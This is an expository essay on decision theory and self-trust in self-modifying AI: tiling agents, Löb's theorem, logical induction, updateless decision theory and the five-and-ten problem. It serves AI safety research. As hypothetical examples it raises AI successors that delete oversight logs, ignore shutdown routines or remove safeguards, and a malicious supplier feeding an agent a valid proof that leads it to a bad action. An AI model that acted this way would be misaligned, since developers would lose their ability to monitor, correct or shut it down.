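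This works if the module can recognise a dangerous plan from any later version, however clever. That is plausible for one arm and one button. But Fallenstein worried about distant descendants running on hardware they find in the world, and no module written today could evaluate their plans. If the module blocks whatever it can't evaluate, improvement stops early. So Steinhardt's approach covers safety needs that a fixed check can express, but the obstacle remains for an agent that must use a general proof to approve successors it can't analyse.

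### Whether high confidence requires proof

Program analysis is itself a way of proving things, so it can't show that proof is unnecessary. Steinhardt's example of human self-prediction is more relevant. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which an emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself, while keeping its values. She expected that an emulation relying on careful human reasoning would end up broken or with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and stopped long before the billionth. Formally verified proof was the only way she knew to reach the necessary confidence for most of the changes.

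To keep the total risk of failure over a billion independent changes at 1 percent, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary human judgement is nowhere near that reliable, and proof probably isn't either. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake in the proof's description of the machine would be far too high. The risks also may not be independent. The same mistaken description could undermine all billion proofs, or a later version of the machine could detect an early mistake and repair it.

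Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had not produced a concrete example of the obstacle, and everything he had seen in AI and verification suggested there wasn't one. Fallenstein conceded that she had only toy models, in which agents reason by logic from an exact description of their environment. She couldn't write down a real-world self-rewriting AI system that ran into the obstacle, because she couldn't write down any real-world general AI system. She also described informally how a real system would use something very much like formal proof for most of its changes, and said this was as close to a concrete case as she could get.

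The informal picture is the bridging assumption, and she supported it by saying that she knew of no alternative. That is a reason to look for alternatives as well as to study proof. To pin down the disagreement, she asked Steinhardt whether he expected there to be a way of reasoning that is more like human thought than like logic, escapes Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a system that rewrites itself. He said that was essentially right. She thought this was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find a safe method by accident. Neither had evidence that could settle the question, so the assumption still had little support.

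Christiano defended the research without it. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result. But no formal framework could yet capture an agent that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and he thought one was worth looking for even if the agent forms its beliefs by some method other than proof. Muehlhauser quoted an earlier remark of Christiano's that nobody expects the world to be destroyed because an AI system couldn't handle the obstacle. The obstacle was a precise problem that existing techniques couldn't solve, which made it a useful test for theories of how an agent reasons about its own reasoning. This defence is easier to sustain than Fallenstein's, but on this view a solution would only clear up a confusion, and someone would still have to show that it made a self-modifying system safer.

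### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Rogers questioned the 2013 paper's definition of trust, under which A trusts B's reasoning if A can prove that B's conclusions will be true. Rogers thought this definition rested on a misunderstanding of what a logic is. A logic's symbols refer to something only under an interpretation, which links them to objects in the world. Whether the rules lead from truths to truths depends on that interpretation. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can follow them perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game, and further deduction from those rules will not reveal the mistake.

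The same is true of A's own reasoning. A can't prove that its deductions have any bearing on its environment. Rogers compared this to David Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone can't justify our expectations about what our actions will cause. People act on their reasoning anyway because they believe that it works. Rogers proposed that an agent should hold the same belief about its logic, outside the logic itself, and claimed that this dissolves the obstacle. The agent would then accept a proof from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power, for the same reason that it accepts its own proofs. It could also revise the belief if conclusions failed in practice, by changing its rules, changing the interpretation, or restricting the situations in which it applies them.

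Abram Demski, who later worked on *Understanding Trust*, objected that the belief just creates a stronger system. Call the agent's logic L. If the agent also believes that L is sound, it is in effect using a larger logic, L′, made up of L plus that belief. L′ supports trust in agents that use L, but the agent now uses L′, so it still can't trust itself. Adding a further belief that L′ is sound extends trust by only one more generation, as in the countdown from T₇. If the agent instead believes that L together with this very belief is sound, Löb's theorem makes the whole system inconsistent.

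Rogers replied that A needs to trust only B's proofs in L. B could even use an inconsistent extension of L, as long as it hands over only valid L-proofs. Demski answered that the obstacle concerns proofs the agent has not yet seen. And if B may act only on proofs in L while A uses something stronger, A has solved the problem by making B a weaker reasoner than itself.

By this point the two were using different definitions of trust. Demski held that A trusts B if A willingly relies on B for critical tasks, and that a solution would have to let A decide to delegate. Rogers thought any definition under which an agent can't trust itself is a bad one, because such an agent would spend its time second-guessing its own actions. Rogers treated whether B will act properly on its proofs as a separate question, close to the general problem of alignment. Demski kept asking for a new agent design, and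 Rogers repeatedly replied that the agent's reasoning doesn't change and that explaining why there was never a problem is a solution.

Demski later returned to the thread and wrote that it had been "wrong and silly" to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle. He noted that the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. He conceded only the point about the definition. He did not endorse Rogers's approach, which he said he still didn't understand, and he had not reread the whole discussion.

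The concession was right, because even the agent in the 2013 paper acts on T's proofs without first proving that T is sound. Its builders wrote that rule into it. If trust required provable soundness, the agent would not trust the theory it acts on. But Demski's objection still holds against the claim that nothing has to change. If an agent acts only on proofs in T, a belief will not lead it to build B unless someone gives that belief a role in the agent's rule for acting.

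The builders could do this directly by letting A take any action that T proves harmless and hand over control to any successor whose code contains the same rule. A can check the code by reading it, without proving that T is sound. If T is sound, the builders can see from outside that no version will ever delete the log. Safety therefore doesn't require provable soundness for this kind of safeguard. But the rule also allows every version to hand over to the next forever without doing anything useful, as in the procrastination paradox.

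All of this also depends on T being sound about the actual world, since each version inherits any mistake. Rogers proposed testing the logic and revising it when it fails. This is reasonable for a chess program, which can lose a game and then correct a mistake about castling. It is less reassuring if nobody can undo the failure that reveals the mistake, in which case the builders again face Fallenstein's question of how to be confident enough beforehand. In later work on self-trust, Demski looks for an answer in probabilities.

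## Self-trust restated with probabilities, 2013–2026

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need proof that its successor's conclusions are true. It can judge them very likely, estimate how well things would go under different successors, and choose the most promising one. Armstrong introduced this approach in April 2013, when he noted on LessWrong that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But as Demski and colleagues point out, he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust itself, which turned out to be difficult for other reasons.

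### Where Löb's proof breaks

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Replacing provability in T with "the agent gives a probability of at least 90 percent" makes L equivalent to "if the agent gives L a probability of at least 90 percent, then φ".

Suppose the agent gives L exactly 90 percent. It then also gives 90 percent to "if I give L at least 90 percent, then φ". To infer φ, it must also believe that it does give L at least 90 percent. If it is 99 percent sure of this, the two beliefs guarantee only that φ has a probability of at least 89 percent. The original proof needs φ to reach the same probability as L, so the remaining steps fail.

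An agent that was completely certain of its own probabilities would lose nothing here, and the proof would go through. The agent therefore avoids Löb's theorem only if it is slightly unsure of what it believes.

In a MIRI draft of June 2013, *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how unsure an agent has to be about its own probabilities. The agent can't consistently know the exact probability it gives to a sentence G that amounts to "I give G a probability below 50 percent". If it knows that the probability is below 50 percent, say 30 percent, it can see that G is true and should give it 100 percent. If it knows that the probability is 50 percent or more, it can see that G is false and should give it zero.

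Their solution was a reflection principle, which holds for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

*If the agent's probability for φ is strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that its probability for φ is strictly between a and b.*

Under this principle the agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. It assigns G a probability of 50 percent and is certain that this probability lies between 49.9 and 50.1 percent, but can't tell whether it is below 50 percent. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities to sentences satisfies the principle.

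An agent with such probabilities can be certain of something about itself that no consistent theory like PA can prove about itself. It gives "0 = 1" probability 0, and by the reflection principle it is certain that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 10 percent. So it is certain that "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the "if" part is false.

No computer can calculate these probabilities. Demski has described MIRI's later tools of this kind as allowing a sort of prophecy, in which a calculation has advance access to the result of any calculation, including its own. An agent with that ability can foresee what its successor will do, so a proof that it trusts the successor doesn't address the Vingean principle, which requires trust without such foresight. Fallenstein also found the procrastination paradox in the 2013 system.

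### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe a reasoner that hasn't finished its calculations. The trillionth decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so an ideal reasoner assigns a probability of either 0 or 100 percent to that digit being a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated it would sensibly say 10 percent. MIRI researchers called this logical uncertainty, though Demski and colleagues now prefer "computational uncertainty".

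The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if someone's beliefs break them, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the person will accept and is bound to lose money on. Demski and colleagues point out that this is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the person does. When the uncertainty is about calculations, it's unclear what "as much" means, since some consequences of what a person knows are easy to work out and others would take centuries.

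Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI dealt with this in *Logical Induction* (2016) by asking only that the bets be hard to find. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A contract on a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Every day the market sets new prices while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are all the programs that can decide quickly, in a precise sense, what to buy and sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets this criterion:

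*No such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.*

For example, suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for "the next digit is a 7" for one digit of π after another. If only about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sold these contracts would make unlimited profits. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some quick program can find a pattern in the digits.

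Garrabrant and his colleagues derived a form of self-trust from this criterion. On the assumption that its probability for a sentence will be above 80 percent at some later date, the inductor now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 80 percent, and any shortfall shrinks toward zero as the days pass. The threshold has to be slightly blurred, for the same reason that the reflection principle leaves a margin. The inductor doesn't have to know what it will believe later, so this is much closer to the trust that the Vingean principle requires. A computer can also run a logical inductor, although far too slowly for practical use.

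The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as time goes on without limit. If the prices of the first billion days were replaced with random numbers, some traders would make large but finite profits during those days. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so the altered reasoner would still be a logical inductor. As Demski and colleagues put it, the early beliefs can be almost anything because the agent hasn't yet had time to think.

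The developers in the successor example must decide on a particular day whether to let their system build a replacement. The self-trust theorem applies only if that day is late enough, and the criterion gives them no way to tell whether it is. The bridging assumption that the day is late enough matters more in safety than in most uses of asymptotic mathematics, because a successor that ignores its shutdown routine may not leave anyone time for the prices to improve.

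The self-trust property also concerns beliefs, whereas the original question was about actions. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for an agent that acts on a logical inductor's estimates. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually trusts its own future choices over those of any fast rule it might adopt instead. But it can compare itself only with rules simple enough to simulate in full, and only over a fixed number of steps. The result is hard to extend to a horizon that keeps moving further away. An agent may believe that a long plan would succeed if it followed through, yet never start, because small doubts about each future action add up to a large doubt about the whole plan.

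### A new definition of trust

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, begins by dividing an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

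The 2013 paper required provable soundness, but this definition is comparative, so an agent can trust a successor that it expects to do badly, as long as none of the available modifications would do better. The definition also measures everything by the agent's own utility. If the agent places no value on logging, a theorem showing that the agent won't rewrite its decision procedure does not protect the log, because the unmodified agent can still switch off logging with an ordinary command. Applying such a theorem to the developers' safeguards requires assuming that the agent's utility already gives them enough weight.

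Demski and colleagues apply the definition to four relationships: an AI system trusting its later versions, agents in general trusting themselves, humans trusting an AI system, and an AI system trusting humans enough not to interfere with correction or shutdown. They consider humans' trust in the AI system perhaps even more important than the system's trust in itself. Their theorems are about an agent's trust in itself because they regard abstract rationality as the easiest place to start. They present the results as sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

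The agents in the theorems use updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its present observation. A policy specifies a response to every observation the agent might make. Some actions change the agent itself by forcing a particular response to some observation. For every such action, the model includes a harmless imitation. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so in a way that no onlooker could detect.

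In this model, any policy that involves self-modification has an "effective" version, which behaves the same from the outside but never modifies anything. A robot with the effective policy only pretends to solder its own wiring, then does what the rewired robot would have done. The model assumes that every modification works perfectly.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, a version that compares complete policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Its one assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

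The proof takes a few lines. Any self-modifying policy has an effective version without self-modification. The two are equally good by Policy Fairness, so the self-modifying policy can't be better than every alternative.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the world could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues give the example of punishing an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python. A real company might similarly give more computing power to systems with shorter code, which would give a system a reason to rewrite itself even if its behaviour stayed the same.

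Theorem 1 meets the formal definition of tiling, but Demski and colleagues do not find it very satisfying. The agent fixes every response in advance with one calculation, so it makes no separate decisions at different times that would require it to trust itself. Even if it repeated the calculation each time it acted, it would do no significant reasoning about its other versions. They also consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent this way, since real agents have to do new thinking in new situations.

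The Vingean principle is meant to rule out this kind of result. The theorem answers the mathematical question but leaves out what made self-trust a problem, as its discoverers pointed out.

### Assuming that the agent's decisions are good

Theorem 2 instead uses a UDT 1.0 agent, which considers one observation at a time and is uncertain how it would respond to the others. This makes the Vingean principle relevant, but it also allows the agent's responses to interfere with one another.

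An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. The best policy is to press green both times. But if the agent thinks it will probably press red in the other round, then pressing red now will probably earn $5 and pressing green will probably earn nothing, so it may press red both times. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to choose whole policies.

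The theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. The button example violates this condition because the green policy is better overall, but the agent judges each green press to be worse.

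With this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did in some situation. The effective version of its policy is just as good overall and prescribes an ordinary action in that situation. By Policy Coordination, the agent must judge the ordinary action to be at least as good, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues object that the agent's self-trust in this proof comes directly from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, rather than from anything about how it makes decisions. Someone who doubts that a system will trust its later choices has just as much reason to doubt Policy Coordination.

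### Trusting a choice that the agent has not made yet

Theorem 3 requires the agent to reason about its decision procedure. Suppose a system makes one decision in the morning and another in the afternoon, when its disk is full and it must either archive the log or delete it. In the morning it can hard-wire the afternoon response or leave it open. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
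- Fine-Grained Fairness: hard-wiring a response is worth the same as pretending to do so and then giving that response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whatever afternoon action my calculation picks as part of the best pair" as it would from that best pair if it knew which actions were in it.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the afternoon action it will choose by its usual rule is the one that belongs to the best pair.
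- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

The proof compares the value of hard-wiring with the value of the best ordinary morning action.

1. Hard-wiring "archive" is worth the same as pretending to hard-wire it and then archiving anyway, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action followed by archiving.
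3. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of an ordinary morning action and an afternoon action.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning action followed by whatever the best-pair calculation picks for the afternoon.
5. By Action Coordination, the usual rule will pick the same afternoon action.
6. The agent knows that it will follow its usual rule, so this condition adds no information. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action, with the afternoon left open.

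Hard-wiring is therefore never strictly better. Demski and colleagues count this as a Vingean result because the agent doesn't know what its afternoon self will do, but trusts that self because of the procedure it will follow.

They also think line 4 comes close to breaking the principle. The agent doesn't have to know its afternoon action, but its estimate of how good that action will be must be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the action. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before choosing it.

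A realistic agent could easily fall short. Suppose archiving would score 7 and deleting would score 3, but the agent hasn't compared them yet and thinks its calculation is equally likely to pick either. It then expects 5 from "whatever my calculation picks". Hard-wiring "archive" is worth 7, so the agent prefers to modify itself. Its afternoon procedure is sound and would have chosen archiving. The agent prefers the modification only because it hasn't done the afternoon's thinking in the morning, and under the Vingean principle it shouldn't have to.

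The assumption is also one-sided, so an agent that expected 9 from its afternoon choice would easily satisfy it. Overconfidence is therefore enough for self-trust in this model, although developers would want the trust to be deserved.

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of what made the original problem worrying, because building a successor can change the response to every later observation, and the successor can build others. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax the restriction considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a point when it has seen all the consequences. This applies to every step toward Fallenstein's millionth version.

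### Acting on beliefs formed too early

All three theorems assume the agent has sensible starting probabilities, and Theorem 3 also assumes it reasons about its own expectations. The 2013 system of Christiano and his co-authors would permit such reasoning but is uncomputable. Logical induction is the obvious replacement, but Demski and colleagues explain why it doesn't fit UDT as it stands.

UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are its worst. Suppose that on its first day it assigns 95 percent probability, for no good reason, to "successors don't need a log", and after a year of calculation it assigns 2 percent. An agent using UDT may keep building successors without logs, because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to on the first day. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has since worked out unless it has a good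 reason not to, but they don't yet know which conditions on its beliefs would ensure this.

A second problem is that UDT needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't clear what a thinker observes when it learns something just by thinking. The paper proposes treating the agent's complete set of current beliefs as the observation. But a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices would be far longer than any sentence that the market prices today.

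In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these oversized sentences, so that each day's price changes count as an ordinary update on new information. The rules permit an agent that is certain its prices will never change, even though they change every day. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and conclude that the rules are incomplete. Like the agent that builds no successors, this agent meets the formal condition trivially. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier tried to combine UDT with logical induction, but they got no tiling theorem, and the paper calls the resulting version of UDT not very good.

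### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

In late 2024, a commenter asked Demski how important the Löbian obstacle still was. He replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough, and that their solutions looked much less suspicious than the ones logicians had found for proof-based agents. He also considered expected value a better description of how agents behave. He thought it was better to prove safety properties of the whole system, show that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong than to try to prove that every action is safe. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

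This is a judgement about which research is more promising, and nobody has refuted the 2013 theorems. The probabilistic theorems have not yet provided the reassurance that proof was supposed to give. The older agents could not establish that their reasoning was sound, and the newer ones assume that they value their future choices highly enough.

The commenter had suggested working on systems whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed, so that complete self-trust would matter less. Demski answered that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. He has also argued that tiling matters even if developers never intend to let a system modify itself, because if the system would remove its safeguards given the chance, they have to keep stopping it.

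Demski could imagine someone completely solving the part of the programme that deals with logical uncertainty without providing much insight into whether humans can trust AI systems, which he saw as the safety problem itself. He suspected that the work on logical uncertainty mainly concerns AI systems trusting other AI systems, in the special case where their values are completely fixed. Human values change, and even the people who hold them don't fully know them. He hoped to extend the theory to agents that are uncertain about what they should value, and then to agents that serve several people who disagree or describe the world in different terms.

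He knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it. But others had not entirely given up on proofs. *Working through a small tiling result*, published on LessWrong in May 2025, considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program fails to prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to its rule restores its self-trust.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

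Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that a UDT agent's separate decisions might communicate with one another. In notes posted to GitHub as abramdemski, Demski recalls that he started with an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, and that he discarded several drafts of a formal version. He also used the project to test how much Anthropic's AI model Claude 4 could help with the details.

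In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), he called the result an incremental improvement. The earlier paper had treated self-modifying actions as a special class whose effects were known and certain. The new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is more realistic, since a system that overloads its server or alarms its developers may be changed without having chosen to edit its code.

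*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is another follow-up, meant to remove the strongest assumption in Theorem 3. It is an undated manuscript on the personal website of Ed, who describes himself as an alignment and quantitative finance researcher studying for a PhD in mathematics. It shows no sign of outside review, so its longer proofs are best treated as unchecked.

Its opening step shows that if the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The undervaluation affects only line 4 of the proof, which loses at most ε. In the example with the log, the agent expected 5 instead of 7, so its preference for hard-wiring was at most 2.

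Ed then claims that an agent facing the same decisions repeatedly can learn to make its average error approach zero. One version of the argument seems to assume that the agent's best action is not a self-modification, which is nearly what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove. Another version avoids this assumption by having the agent try every combination of ordinary first actions and later responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently, so if deleting the log is a possible response, the agent has to do it infinitely often to learn that it shouldn't.

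Even if the proofs are correct, an average error that shrinks toward zero is a weak guarantee of safety. An agent that makes a serious mistake on day 1, day 10, day 100 and so on meets that guarantee, but it never stops making serious mistakes. The manuscript would replace an unrealistic assumption about what the agent knows with the same kind of long-run guarantee that logical induction provides.

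Demski's hopes for 2026 rest mostly on other work. His *understanding trust project update* points to Eisenstat's "condensation", a theory of how concepts form. He thinks it may soon help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still holds when an agent changes how it describes the world. In *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, he says a proposed safety technique is only as good as the safety argument for it. He wants researchers to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously, though he calls a proof from no assumptions impossible. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build the part of the argument in which one agent trusts another, and he still starts with self-trust because it is the simpler case.

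## Reasoning about one's own choices becomes decision theory, 2009–2017

The agents in Demski and colleagues' tiling theorems can assign different values to hard-wiring a response and leaving it open. The theorems take these values as given. To calculate them, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each possible action, including those it won't take. This is surprisingly hard for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

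*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty by contrast with playing a video game. The player is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that give the best result. But when an AI system decides whether to archive or delete its log, its decision is the output of a program running on a computer inside the world, and that program will produce only one output. If the system knows its own code well enough to predict that it will archive the log, it isn't clear what it should imagine when it considers deleting the log.

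The world may also contain copies of the program, or people who can predict what it will do. Developers might run a thousand copies at once, or test one copy before deciding what to let the others do. When one copy considers acting differently, should it imagine the others acting differently too?

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about predicted choices since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only box B or take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the player to take only box B, and has left it empty otherwise.

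| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Someone who takes only box B has probably found it full, so this choice is worth 99 percent of $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who takes both boxes has probably found box B empty, so that choice is worth 1 percent of $1,001,000 plus 99 percent of $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B.

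Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects, holding fixed everything that the action can't influence. The predictor has already acted, so the player can't change what is in box B. Whatever the chance that it is full, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. A player who follows CDT therefore takes both, but the predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the player usually leaves with $1,000.

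EDT looks better here, but it has trouble in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion in the arteries both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. But refusing doesn't change whether it has the lesion, so it gives up a pleasure for nothing. Some versions of EDT avoid this mistake, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

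The same disagreement arises in a prisoner's dilemma between perfect psychological twins. The two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, since one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. Twins who both follow CDT therefore get $1,000 each, while twins who both follow EDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

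### Paying Omega

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, posted a thought experiment called *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which CDT and EDT make the same choice. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people reliably, has tossed a fair coin. It tells the player that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay on tails.

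Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, so CDT and EDT both refuse. Before the toss, someone who would pay on tails could expect

*½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,*

while someone who would refuse could expect nothing. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing if Omega asked them beforehand. They therefore have a reason to modify themselves before the toss, which connects this puzzle to the earlier work on self-trust.

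A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. An agent willing to pay Omega then expects to gain $4,950 × (1 − p), and an unwilling one expects $10,000 × p, so willingness is better only if p is below about 33 percent. So whether to pay depends on how likely the agent considered each situation before it observed anything.

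In August 2009 Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, proposed the rule that became updateless decision theory (UDT). *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the decision maker as a program that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The universe is a larger program that runs the decision maker inside it. An agent unsure which universe it is in considers a list of universe programs and chooses the output that makes them run in the way it most prefers. It keeps a program on the list even if its current input rules that program out.

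McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the later version, which chooses a whole policy at once. For each policy f, the agent calculates

*EU(f) = the sum, over all histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E).*

A history E describes one way everything the agent cares about might turn out, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. M(f, E) is the probability of E given that the agent's policy is f. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility (EU) and gives the response that policy assigns to the present input.

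In Nesov's case, a policy of paying on tails leads to two equally likely histories, one in which the agent loses $100 and one in which it gains $10,000. This policy has an expected utility of 4,950. A policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the UDT agent pays.

This calculation works only if M links the $10,000 to the policy of paying, which requires M to contain the information that Omega's prediction would be different if the agent's program gave a different output. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply such probabilities, so UDT specifies how to use answers to the question "What would happen if I acted differently?" but not how to find them. In his version of the example, the agent has to look inside Omega's prediction routine and estimate how accurate it is. Dai had not proved anything at this point, nor claimed to, and he listed uncertainty about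 mathematics as an open problem, along with translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Replacing intuition with proof

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 LessWrong post, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a way for an agent to work out the consequences of its possible actions. The agent is a program A inside a universe program U, which returns a number for how well things went. A has access to the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u". Then it takes the action with the highest proven u.

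This handles Newcomb's problem well if the predictor is perfect. U runs A once to determine whether to fill box B, and again to determine which boxes the player takes. Two runs of the same program give the same result, so A can prove that U returns 1,000,000 if A takes one box and 1,000 if A takes both. A then takes one box, although its choice has no physical effect on the contents.

Slepnev regarded this as progress, because a deterministic program that knew everything about itself now had a usable notion of what it "could" do. He noted that this notion worked only for an agent's own choices, and that an agent reasoning this way about a different agent would "fail miserably".

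### The five-and-ten problem

But the notion was unreliable even for an agent's own choices. In logic, "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true whenever A doesn't return 10, whatever U would have returned if A had. The same kind of vacuous truth let an agent with no successors satisfy every condition on its successors. Fallenstein was the first to point out that such vacuous truths could mislead a UDT agent.

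Suppose an agent, A, can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. U returns the amount taken. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, A spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x is greater than y. If A finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect the search to fail. But consider this sentence, P:

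*If A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0.*

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, A will find it and take the $5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
5. The first four steps only trace what the two programs do, so A's formal theory can prove step 4.
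6. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P has a proof, then P" also proves P.
7. A finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

The proof contains no mistake, and its conclusion is true because the agent takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search leads the agent to the proof. But the agent needed to know how much it would have had if it had taken the $10, which is obviously $10. The formal version required only a true if-then sentence about an action the agent doesn't take, and such a sentence is true whatever amount it names.

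Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by building the agent to take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A more even-handed agent would accept the first proofs it found about both actions. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the sensible proofs are very short in such a simple universe. But rewriting U to do the same thing in a more complicated way lengthens the sensible proofs and barely lengthens the misleading one. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from outside and acts on it if it checks that the proof is valid and the proof shows that some action is best. A malicious supplier can give it a valid proof that leads it to a bad action.

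The agents in the 2013 tiling paper don't have this problem. As Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, they only have to prove that if they take a certain action, they will achieve their goal. They then take that action, so the statement can't be vacuously true. An agent satisfied with any amount above $7 would be safe for the same reason. But an agent that compares actions can go wrong, even if it takes the $10 by default and does something else only when it can prove that the alternative is better. It might prove that it would get $1 if it took the $10, and then take the $5 instead, which makes the claim about the $10 vacuously true.

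### Attempts to repair the agent

Slepnev fixed the simple case. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* first finds a proof about the consequences of each action, then searches much further for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers dare each other to swerve.

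This odd-sounding rule blocks the misleading proof. Suppose the agent has proved that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can also easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so together they prove that it won't. The longer search would find this combined proof, and under the rule the agent would then take the $10, so its theory would have proved something false. A sound theory can't prove anything false, so if the agent's theory is sound, the misleading proof doesn't exist.

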